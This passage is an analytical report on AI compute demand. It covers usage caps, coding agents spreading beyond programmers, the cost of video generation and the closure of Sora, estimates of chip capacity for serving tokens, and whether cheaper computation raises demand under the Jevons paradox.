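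Such limits can have a large effect even if most employees never reach them, because a few people account for most of the use. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users consumed 79% of the tokens. But spending can fall much more than token use when prices drop. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the price per million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September. At those prices, $200 in September would buy at least a third more tokens than $300 in June. The caps also hadn't stopped market-wide growth, since Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the third quarter, after many caps had taken effect.

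Subscribers face a different limit because they pay a flat fee. Another run costs them nothing until they reach the provider's usage limit, so the provider decides how much its heaviest users can consume. In May 2026, Willison wrote in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that the $100-a-month plans from both companies were a fantastic deal for heavy users of coding agents, while business customers were now paying API prices. Anthropic reduced its limits at busy hours and stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw and similar programs on its Pro and Max plans, while OpenAI let OpenClaw users run agents through a $23 subscription. When limits like Anthropic's restrict use because chips are scarce, new chips can raise consumption quickly without any new customers.

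### Agents outside programming

Some of the cuts came after agents had spread beyond coding. ITPro reports that Accenture told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks after people who weren't engineers had run up costs on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides.

OpenAI has the most data on the spread of coding agents beyond developers. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold among organisations. Both groups started very small. Non-developers made up about a fifth of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June, according to The Next Web. Inside OpenAI, the median legal employee generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

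Use elsewhere was still much lighter. In the four weeks before 11 June, 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users and fewer than 1% of its individual users had used Codex. Among legal staff at outside organisations, Johnston and colleagues found that the average user generated only 1.9% of their output tokens with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. But Codex produced 17.6% of the group's total output tokens, because its few users relied on it heavily. If their colleagues took up agents too, token use could rise a great deal even if OpenAI gained no new customers.

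How far agents raise demand for computing power will depend partly on how easily people can check the results. A programmer can often have an agent run tests and correct its own mistakes before anyone looks at the code. Legal and financial documents rarely come with such tests, and a lawyer who has to read every contract an agent drafts can't keep several agents busy.

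## Video generation

Generating a few seconds of video can take more computation than thousands of ordinary chatbot answers. If people made videos as often as they ask chatbots questions, video models would need an enormous number of chips. OpenAI tried to make video generation an everyday habit with its Sora app, but closed it after less than seven months.

### How a video model works

Most video models use *diffusion*. During training, engineers add random noise to real videos and the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's text. It refines all the frames together, which helps a face or a car look the same throughout.

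The model works on a compressed version of the clip, divided into small units that play the same role as tokens in text. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, analysed Wan 2.1, an open model from Alibaba. They give the number of units as

*units = (1 + frames/4) × (height/16) × (width/16)*

with height and width in pixels. An 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 has about 76,000 units, as many as the tokens in a short novel. By default, the model goes through all of them in each of 50 steps. The total cost is roughly

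*computation ≈ steps × passes per step × (a × units + b × units²)*

where *a* and *b* depend on the size of the model. The squared term comes from attention, which compares every unit with every other. Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of units, so the attention part of the computation quadruples while most of the rest doubles. Doubling both the height and the width quadruples the number of units and makes the attention part 16 times as large.

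If attention accounts for 70% of the computation needed to generate a five-second clip, a ten-second clip takes 3.4 times as much computation and a 30-second clip takes 27 times as much. Companies that sell 30-second clips probably use shortcuts to avoid some of this increase, but they don't publish how much computation each clip takes.

Delavande and colleagues checked the formula by running Wan 2.1 on an H100. Resource use rose in direct proportion to the number of steps and stayed within 2% of the prediction. The predictions for length and resolution were off by 7% to 14% on average.

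Sharing a chip among many users saves money when generating text, but it saves little when generating video, because one clip is enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Wan 2.1, for example, ran at about 46% of the H100's peak speed.

### The energy in one clip

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's B200 chips used to generate text and video, with each model at its most efficient setting. The last column below shows each figure as a multiple of the average for an ordinary chat answer.

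| Output | Energy used by the chips | Multiple of a chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, about 700 tokens | 184 joules | 1 |
| Reasoning answer, about 7,000 tokens | 4,625 joules | 25 |
| Video clip, most frugal model | 26,000 joules | 140 |
| Video clip, HunyuanVideo | 1.16 million joules | 6,300 |

HunyuanVideo, an open model from Tencent, used the most energy because it made 129 frames at 720p, or about five seconds of video. The larger version of Wan 2.1 used a quarter as much at 832 × 480. When Delavande and colleagues ran it at 1280 × 720, which has 2.3 times as many pixels, the chip used about 4.5 times as much energy as in the other study. The increase is close to what the squared term predicts, although the two groups used different chips.

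At the higher resolution, one H100 needed 31 minutes to make a clip of just over five seconds. At $2 an hour, that costs about a dollar. Commercial services may be much more efficient, since all these measurements come from open models at their default settings. Chung and colleagues found that moving from H100s to the newer B200s typically saved 35% of the energy for text but only 4% for video.

### Sora

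OpenAI previewed its first Sora model in February 2024 and released it that December. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the release of the second version, along with a phone app, on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description, or uploaded their own faces, and got a ten-second video with sound a few minutes later. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store even though people needed an invitation to use it.

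OpenAI soon ran short of chips for Sora. Free users could at first make 30 videos a day and buy about ten more for $4, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. On 30 October, Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable". TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that by the end of the year, OpenAI had cut the free allowance to six videos a day, and Peebles wrote that its GPUs were "melting".

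People were also losing interest in Sora. The app peaked at roughly a million users soon after launch and later fell below 500,000, according to the fullest account, *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, Wall Street Journal, 2026). Disney agreed in December to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but this didn't save the app. The Sora team was about to train a new model for making videos in ChatGPT when OpenAI calculated the cost and cancelled the run.

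On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Its statement mentioned growing demand for compute, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and chips on fewer products. Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement, and Disney never paid the $1 billion. The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on Sora, according to 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*.

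OpenAI had reasons besides compute to close Sora. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* notes that the closure also removed a source of copyright and safety disputes. But Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on its next model. Researchers who could see how the company allocated its chips had been surprised by how many the Sora team had.

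### A million dollars a day, or fifteen

Reports give two very different figures for Sora's cost. The lower one comes from Jin and Toonkel, who cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter and wrote that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". Other outlets, including 80 Level and The Decoder, reported that loss as a cost. A loss is cost minus revenue, so Sora's full cost must have been somewhat higher.

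The $15 million a day is an estimate that Forbes published in autumn 2025. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip might cost OpenAI $1.30. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. Futurism, which repeated the estimate, warned that it depended on uncertain assumptions about chip prices, efficiency and the number of videos.

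The estimate of $15 million a day looks much too high. If the million users at the peak were daily users, as Kotaku reads the Journal's figure, each would have had to make 11 or 12 clips a day to reach it. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, $15 million a day would rent about 390,000 H100e, nearly half of the chips that served OpenAI's users at the end of 2025. A million dollars a day would rent about 26,000, or 1.5% of OpenAI's whole fleet. At Mathivanan's price, it would also pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half for each of the remaining 500,000 users.

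So the lower figure is better supported, although it rests on a single anonymous source. The higher one may have been more accurate in the first weeks, when the free limit was 30 clips. Neither clearly includes the chips the Sora team used for research.

Low revenue per chip had more to do with Sora's closure than the number of chips it used. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a clip that costs $1.30 to make uses about 39 minutes of one chip's time. OpenAI sold extra clips for about 40 cents each, or roughly 60 cents per chip-hour, and most clips were free. The same chip could earn several times as much running coding agents for paying businesses. While chips are scarce, a company has good reason to drop the use that earns the least per chip-hour, even if many people enjoy it.

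That reasoning applies less to companies that make money from video in other ways. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) points out that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou, which had taken the lead in video models before Sora closed, each own a large video platform. They can train their models on those platforms' videos and earn advertising money from AI videos even if few people pay to make them.

Chips could also become plentiful. A use that earns 60 cents an hour is worth keeping if the chip would otherwise stand idle, so video might use some of the spare chips in a downturn. But it wouldn't earn enough to justify buying new ones at today's prices.

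Sora may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a new company founded by Peebles, the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and a former Dropbox finance chief. The company would turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, the two sides hadn't agreed terms, and it wasn't clear whether the company would get the model itself.

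### The market in late 2026

Other companies have kept improving their video models. By November 2026, clips of 15 to 30 seconds with sound had become standard, and one of the three best models was free to download, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, Runway's Gen-4.5 led the Artificial Analysis ranking, in which people compare clips without knowing which model made them (Runway, 2025).

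| Company | Model | Release | What is known about use or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | Price cut by 30% |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | Seedance reaches nearly 95% of the short-drama industry |
| Kuaishou | Kling 4.0 | October 2026 | Kling earned over 850 million yuan in the second quarter |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | December 2025 | Priced about the same as the previous model |

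Google's model took first place in two of these rankings on 5 November. Seedance 2.5 makes 30 seconds of video in one pass and can then extend the clip several times, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Kling 4.0 also makes 30-second clips. The figure for Seedance's share of short dramas (serials with very short episodes for phones) comes from DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

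These serials are the clearest sign of lasting demand. The average number of short dramas active each day on Kuaishou's platform rose more than 350% between January and September, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). AI has made them cheaper to produce, and advertising spending in this part of Kuaishou's business more than doubled in a year. A studio that sells its videos can afford to pay for each clip, but most people who made jokes with Sora had no financial reason to do so.

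Consumer video apps can have many users and still earn very little. PixVerse, a Chinese app, had 16 million monthly users in March 2026 but annual revenue of just over $40 million, according to DoNews, or about $2.50 per monthly user. The Chinese company Shengshu charges as little as 0.09 yuan (about 1.3 cents) per second for its Vidu Q4 model. Even at that price, $2.50 would buy about three minutes of video a year.

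Users often have to generate a clip several times before they get a usable one, because a character's face changes between shots or a sign turns into gibberish. Testers for DoNews spent 100 yuan (about $15) on a few videos. Failed attempts increase the demand for chips, but better models need fewer tries. Kling also now lets users correct part of a clip instead of regenerating all of it.

Some videos no longer need a video model. Claude Opus 5.5 can write code that draws animations and assembles them with narration. DoNews reported in November that one user made a promotional video this way for $2. Users can change a scene by editing a few lines of code. The method works well for charts, explanations and moving text, but not for realistic scenes with actors.

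### Fewer steps

Using fewer refinement steps is one of the most direct ways to reduce the computation needed to generate video. Engineers can train a second model to reach in a few steps the result that the original reaches in 50. Wan-style models also usually need two passes per step to follow the user's text closely, and engineers can train the second model to use only one. Going from 50 steps with two passes each to four steps with one pass each would cut the main computation by a factor of 25.

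Delavande and colleagues measured 0.14 watt-hours per clip for AnimateDiff, which uses four steps, and 415 for the larger Wan 2.1. AnimateDiff is also a smaller model and made only 16 frames at a lower resolution, which accounts for most of the nearly 3,000-fold difference. Using too few steps can make motion and detail worse.

Kuaishou sells Kling 4.0 Flash, a faster, cheaper version of its model, for short dramas and advertisements, but it hasn't disclosed how many steps this version uses. As with shorter reasoning, such savings lower demand for chips unless customers make more video.

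### Worlds that respond to the user

An interactive *world model* generates a scene that changes as the user moves or acts. It can't refine a whole clip at once, because later frames depend on what the user does next. It has to produce frames continuously, fast enough that the user doesn't notice a delay. PixVerse R1, released in January 2026, does this at 1080p, according to Sina.

Interactive video could require far more computation than ordinary video. Millions of people can watch a finished clip without any further generation, but every interactive session is new and occupies chips until the user leaves. Generating video in real time for one user would take about 350 H100s at the speed Delavande and colleagues measured for the larger Wan 2.1 model, and two for LTX-Video, a much faster model with a lower resolution.

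Suppose engineers could run a world model on one H100 per user. A million simultaneous users would then need a million H100e, about a sixteenth of all the AI compute running at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, an hour of use a day would cost the company $60 a month per user, several times the price of a typical streaming subscription. World models for entertainment would have the same problem as Sora unless computation became much cheaper or people paid far more.

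Robotics may be a better-paying use, because a robot can practise a task in a generated world before trying it in the real one. OpenAI kept its Sora researchers for this purpose. AMI Labs' more abstract world models should take less computation than models that generate every pixel.

### Video's share of compute

No published figures show that video is taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Google and ByteDance don't report how many chips they use for video. ByteDance plans capital expenditure of about 200 billion yuan a year, but that figure covers everything from recommendation systems to chatbots.

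Kuaishou provides the best evidence of growth. It expects capital expenditure of 26 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, with the 2026 money going mainly to compute for Kling and its other large models, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Investors also put nearly $3 billion into Kling in October, at a valuation of about $18 billion.

Kling's sales are still small by comparison. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026) reports that its second-quarter revenue was more than 850 million yuan, over three times the figure a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is about $500 million. If Kling spent all of it renting chips at $1.60 per H100e-hour, it could rent about 36,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

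Revenue that triples in a year roughly keeps pace with the world's stock of chips, which also tripled in 2025. Brokers then expected no growth in Kling's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Kuaishou said sales rose again after Kling 4.0 opened to everyone in October. But the company had done most of its capital spending for the year by June. It now plans to rent more of Kling's compute, which would make it easier to cut back if sales disappoint.

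## Whether existing chips can serve the tokens people want

Chatbots, coding agents and video apps all use the same stock of chips, so their combined demand could exceed supply even if none of them grew very fast alone. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the chips already sold could produce. They found that supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, and concluded that a "compute crunch" was near if it hadn't already begun. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the article gives their views, not those of the whole organisation.

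### One rack, step by step

Emberson and Sevilla imagined all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72 that work as a single machine. By the end of 2025 it had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, together about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. A GB200 rack can perform up to 720 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. At 4 bits each, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes.

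The model rests on one simplification. A chip can do arithmetic on one part of a language model while it fetches the next part, so

*time = the longer of computing time and data-moving time*

The table applies this to a GB200 rack that serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

| Stage | Computing time (ms) | Data-moving time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
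| Decode, all 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

Moving the parameters out of memory once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. In prefill, the rack does this once for everybody. In decode, it does so again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which gives the 868 milliseconds, and it also has to fetch every user's KV cache. (For decode's computing time, Epoch AI's derivation has 0.3 milliseconds per user at one point and 0.5 at the next. The totals use 0.5.)

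Arithmetic therefore limits prefill, and memory limits decode. Engineers take advantage of this with *chunked prefill*: while the rack waits for memory during decode, its arithmetic units start reading the next group's input. The work of the two stages then overlaps, and one full cycle takes

*cycle time = the longer of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds*

With 100 users, the second expression is larger, at 919 milliseconds. The rack writes 100,000 tokens in that time, or about 109,000 per second. With 869 users, the two expressions are equal and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users beyond that point makes answers slower without increasing the number of tokens per second.

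Most providers probably also use *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This can triple decode speed when memory is the limit, but it doesn't speed up prefill. When the calculation includes speculative decoding and treats attention in more detail, the estimated throughput of one rack is a little over 600,000 tokens per second.

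Real racks are slower, so Emberson and Sevilla corrected their estimate with InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a vendor-neutral benchmark of AI chips and the software that runs on them. They took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design as K2.6, and adjusted three numbers to fit their predictions to the measured speeds. The best fit put arithmetic at 65% of its peak speed, memory at 30% and the delay per token at 5 milliseconds. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip.

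This correction is based on 111 test runs but is still uncertain. Without it, the model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less in the fastest tests. Even the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the rack figure is an extrapolation. The correction is also fitted to the median run so that badly configured tests don't distort it, but some everyday services are presumably badly configured too.

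### Why long inputs cut output so sharply

In the corrected model, all 48,000 racks together produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000.

Most of the loss comes from attention. In the short case, prefill takes a millisecond of computing per user, with about 0.7 milliseconds spent multiplying by the parameters and about 0.3 on attention. When the input is sixteen times as long, the parameter multiplication takes sixteen times as long, or about 11 milliseconds. Attention grows with the square of the length, so it takes 256 times as long, or roughly 75 milliseconds. Prefill now takes about 86 milliseconds per user, and the rack still generates only 1,000 tokens for each. Total output falls by a smaller factor than prefill time rises, partly because the rack also has to generate the answers, and that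 work grows more slowly.

But the 500 million figure is probably too low for coding agents, because the model treats every request as new. An agent's input is mostly text that the chips have already processed and cached. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe a part they added to the InferenceX benchmark in August, based on coding-agent sessions in which more than 95% of the input came from the cache. They also report that long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference.

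With 95% of a 128,000-token input in the cache, prefill would take 4 to 8 milliseconds of computing per user at peak arithmetic speed, instead of 86. Memory then becomes the limit, because the rack still has to fetch about 4.5 gigabytes of stored history for each token it writes. At 30% of peak memory speed, fetching the history for 1,000 tokens would take about 26 milliseconds, compared with about 130 milliseconds for prefill without the cache at 65% of peak arithmetic speed. By this rough calculation, the same chips could serve about five times as many agent tokens as the published figure, or around 2.5 billion per second.

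### Tokens people already use

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its services. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, about 5 billion per second.

These totals very likely include both input and output tokens, while the capacity figures count only output. If people sent eight input tokens for every output token, 5 billion tokens per second would include about 560 million output tokens, less than 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could generate. If every request had 128,000 input tokens, output would be about 39 million tokens per second, or 8% of the 500 million that the chips could generate with inputs that long. Either way, the racks sold by the end of 2025 could have served all the world's tokens several times over with a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

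The case for a coming shortage therefore depends on growth. The counts from Google and Exponential View have both been rising about tenfold a year. Epoch AI expects capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4 times a year, in line with arithmetic speed. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1 times, but in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. If these rates continued, demand would reach capacity after

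*years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)*

Emberson and Sevilla estimate that programmers alone could use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if about 14 million of them used AI as much as the heavy users at Meta and Apple. The 14 million is 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers, because 47% of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI every day. For the upper figure, Emberson and Sevilla assume each programmer spends $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, which buys 25 million output tokens. The same money buys only about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, which would lower the upper figure to about 800 million tokens per second.

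The table shows how long the existing margin would last in each case, counting from early 2026.

| Demand | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens served worldwide | 3.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
| Programmers, low estimate | 4.3 years | 3.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Programmers, high estimate | 1.5 years | 0.4 years | already short |

A shortage is near only if programmers use agents very heavily with long inputs. Caching would delay the dates in the last column by about a year and a half, but the high estimate would still exceed capacity today.

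Larger models would bring all the dates forward. Nobody outside the companies knows how big the models behind these token counts are. Kimi K2.6 is priced at $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Kimi's price is close to cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token almost four times as expensive to produce as a Kimi token. If everyone used a model of that size, demand would reach capacity a little over a year earlier.

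The tenfold growth is also hard to interpret. Companies can't serve more tokens than their chips can produce, so token counts can outgrow capacity for only so long. If token counts really grew tenfold in a year while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, then either many chips had been idle, or the average token came to require as little as a third of the computation it once did. Some of the growth probably came from smaller models, and some from agents resending their history, which adds many tokens to the count but little new computation. Prices also fell, so part of the growth came from people buying more tokens because they were cheap. GPT-4o, for example, cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch.

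People also didn't ask for many of the tokens. Google is probably the world's largest producer of tokens because it writes AI summaries for its search results. Searchers don't pay for these summaries, and if Google ran short of chips, it could write them with a small model or show fewer of them. Token totals count a token in a search summary the same as one that a company buys to fix its software, but the summary token is much weaker evidence of what anyone would pay for.

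### A million times in two years

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a far larger claim, that demand rose a millionfold in two years. One can test this by separating inference compute into its factors: users, tasks per user, tokens per task and computation per token.

Multiplying the first three gives the total number of tokens. At tenfold growth a year, that total rises a hundredfold in two years. Demand could then have risen a millionfold only if the computation per token had risen ten-thousandfold. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so a model that needed ten thousand times as much computation would use 320 trillion. Longer inputs add some computation, but even in the example above, going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the computing time per input token only about fivefold, and caching removes most of that. Even a generous tenfold increase per token would raise demand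 only a thousandfold, which is a thousandth of Huang's figure.

A programmer who switches from chatbots to agents could plausibly use more than a thousand times as many tokens, given the 1,200-fold difference that Bai and colleagues found. The hundredfold growth in total tokens worldwide already includes the tokens that agents use, so multiplying the two figures to get a number above 100,000 would count the same growth twice. It would also assume that everyone has switched to agents, and most people haven't.

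The compute people actually used can't have risen a millionfold in two years, because the chips in operation couldn't have supplied it. At 3.4 times a year, capacity grows less than twelvefold in two years, and OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Huang may have meant the amount of computing people would like to have, but that depends on the price, so the claim can't be checked without one.

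### Rationing in the spring of 2026

When a company has more customers than its chips can serve, it can raise prices or ration usage. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic rationed usage by lowering the default reasoning effort, cutting subscribers' quotas at peak hours, and giving them incentives to use its models at quieter times.

The service also became less reliable. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, a blog post from about March 2026, cited Anthropic's status page for the previous 30 days. Claude.ai had been available 98.92% of the time, which means nearly eight hours of downtime. The API, which business customers use to build their own products, had been available 99.26% of the time, and Claude Code 99.68%. Alderson thinks the large labs undercount their downtime. In January he had written that a compute crunch was coming, and by March he thought it had already begun.

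The outages are weaker evidence of a chip shortage, because software faults also cause them. The quotas are harder to explain without one, especially since Anthropic applied them at the busiest hours. Its later spending on expensive short-term compute also points to a shortage.

It's less clear how much the customers Anthropic turned away would have paid. Subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra for more use, so they have little reason to limit it. The quotas show that people wanted more than Anthropic could supply at its posted prices, but not that they would have paid enough to cover the cost of the extra chips. Chip rental prices are a better guide to that.

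The rationing can also be reconciled with the estimate that the world's tokens needed only 3% to 8% of the capacity of Nvidia's newest racks. If every token came from a model as large as GPT-5.5, the share would be almost four times as high. The largest labs also use about half their compute for research, which would double the share. Companies need enough chips for their busiest hour, so if peak use were twice the average, the share would double again. Together, these adjustments would raise 3% to more than 40%, and the 8% for long inputs without caching to more than the whole capacity.

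These assumptions are high because small models generate many of the world's tokens, and the racks make up less than half of the world's AI computing speed. But a company can't use its competitors' idle chips, so it can run short while others have spare capacity. OpenAI let subscribers run OpenClaw agents while Anthropic blocked them, which suggests that OpenAI had more chips to spare that spring.

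### How many agents the next chips could run

Supply has grown faster than the May model assumed, at least for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found in November that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. The difference makes sense because agents depend mainly on memory, which has been improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory speed of all the AI chips shipped has been growing 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year, demand growing tenfold a year would still overtake it, but would take about 40% longer than if capacity grew 3.4 times a year.

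Whether there will be enough work for all this capacity depends partly on how many AI agents it can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that number for the chips of the next two years. The estimate is based on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. Four chip designers bought more than 90% of this memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its supply is also a good guide to the number of AI chips. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300-class chips the memory shipments expected from 2025 through 2027 would allow, then multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once.

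By this estimate, existing chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models, where an agent is one session that never stops. Running 168 hours a week, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million people in 40-hour jobs. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, so the choice of model affects the total more than any uncertainty about the hardware. Hours are a crude measure of work, because agents are faster than people at many tasks and their results vary in quality.

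Not all of these chips will serve customers. If a fifth of them did, they could run 7 to 34 million agents around the clock. To use that many agent-hours in a 40-hour work week, each of the 14 million programmers who use AI daily would need to run two to ten agents at once the whole time. Heavy users at OpenAI already run that many at times, but by June 2026 most Codex users outside OpenAI had never run two at once. People in other jobs could use some of the capacity, and agents that work through the night would use more.

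Li and Bye make a similar comparison in money. If a fifth of the compute served tokens at today's API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Customers would have to spend several times more than the trend implies to use all this capacity at current prices. Delays in building data centres would give customers more time to reach that level of spending, because some of the chips shipped in 2027 won't be running until later.

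## Cheaper computation and whether it lowers demand

All these capacity estimates assume that the model stays the same, but an answer of a given quality takes less computation every year. If people wanted a fixed number of answers, demand for chips would shrink as a result. Use has instead grown several-fold a year, and the question is whether the efficiency gains caused some of that growth or held it back.

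### Jevons's argument and the condition behind it

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient furnaces and steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, not make its coal last longer as many people hoped. An engine that burned less coal made steam power cheaper, so factories, mines and railways found more uses for it. He wrote that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

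Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*. Suppose engineers cut the computation per answer by a factor *g*, and competition forces companies to pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls by a factor *g*. People then buy *g^e* times as many answers. Each takes 1/*g* as much computation as before, so total compute changes by

*g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)*

The table shows the result when answers become four times as efficient.

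| Elasticity | Answers bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | falls by three-quarters |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times as many | falls by about a third |
| 1 | 4 times as many | no change |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | doubles |

Spending and compute change by the same factor only if the price of an answer and the computation it takes fall in proportion. If a company halves its price by giving up profit, with no gain in efficiency, then at an elasticity of 0.7 its customers use 62% more compute and pay 19% less. Cheaper chips also lower the price of an answer but not the computation it takes, so the number of H100-equivalents in use rises by a factor of *g^e*, and only the money spent on them follows the formula.

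Demand also grows for reasons unrelated to price. If better models and new users would have tripled demand anyway, a fourfold efficiency gain at an elasticity of 0.7 would still leave compute use doubling. Other causes also complicate Jevons's own example. A threefold saving and a tenfold rise in coal use imply an elasticity of about 3 if price explains the whole rise, but coal was only part of the cost of iron, and railway building in Britain was also raising demand for iron at the time.

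### Where the savings come from

Better training methods let a lab reach the same result with less computation. Using data through 2023, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

Small models have also caught up with older large ones. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could score that high. Such comparisons somewhat overstate small models' abilities, because developers can train them on text that resembles the test.

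The software that runs AI models improves in smaller steps. OpenAI reported that better kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. It also reported that experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI expects such gains to come faster as its models do more of the engineering.

Chips improve more slowly than models do. Epoch AI has estimated that computing speed per dollar rises by around 30% a year. The move from H100s to GB200s raised computing speed per watt by about 75%.

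These savings multiply together. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also estimated how much of that fall comes from better algorithms, using only open models to limit the effect of changing profit margins and removing the fall in hardware prices. The estimate was about threefold a year. At that rate, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise compute use by 73% a year, and an elasticity of 0.7 would lower it by 28%. Both changes are small compared with the tenfold yearly growth in tokens.

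### Estimates of the elasticity

Studies that try to isolate the effect of price mostly find an elasticity close to one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, gives preliminary short-run estimates just above one. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, gives an estimate of almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's use. OpenRouter's earlier study, *State of AI*, found demand inelastic overall, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that their total consumption soared.

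A fourfold efficiency gain raises compute use by 15% if the elasticity is 1.1 and lowers it by 13% if the elasticity is 0.9. If these studies are right, efficiency gains have little effect on demand for chips in the short run, and the growth in demand has come from other causes. Over several years the elasticity is probably higher, since companies need time to build products around cheap models.

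The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, estimates much higher elasticities, 4.3 among customers of the payments company Ramp and 6.8 on OpenRouter. He appears to attribute all the growth in tokens to the fall in price. His inputs are also not quite consistent. On Ramp, tokens grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, so the price per token must have fallen by 58%, not the 43% he reports, which would lower the elasticity to 2.8.

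Tunguz also points to Anthropic, whose quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025. But many programmers started using agents because of Opus 4.5, so some of the growth may have come from customers who bought it because it could finally do the job rather than because it cost less.

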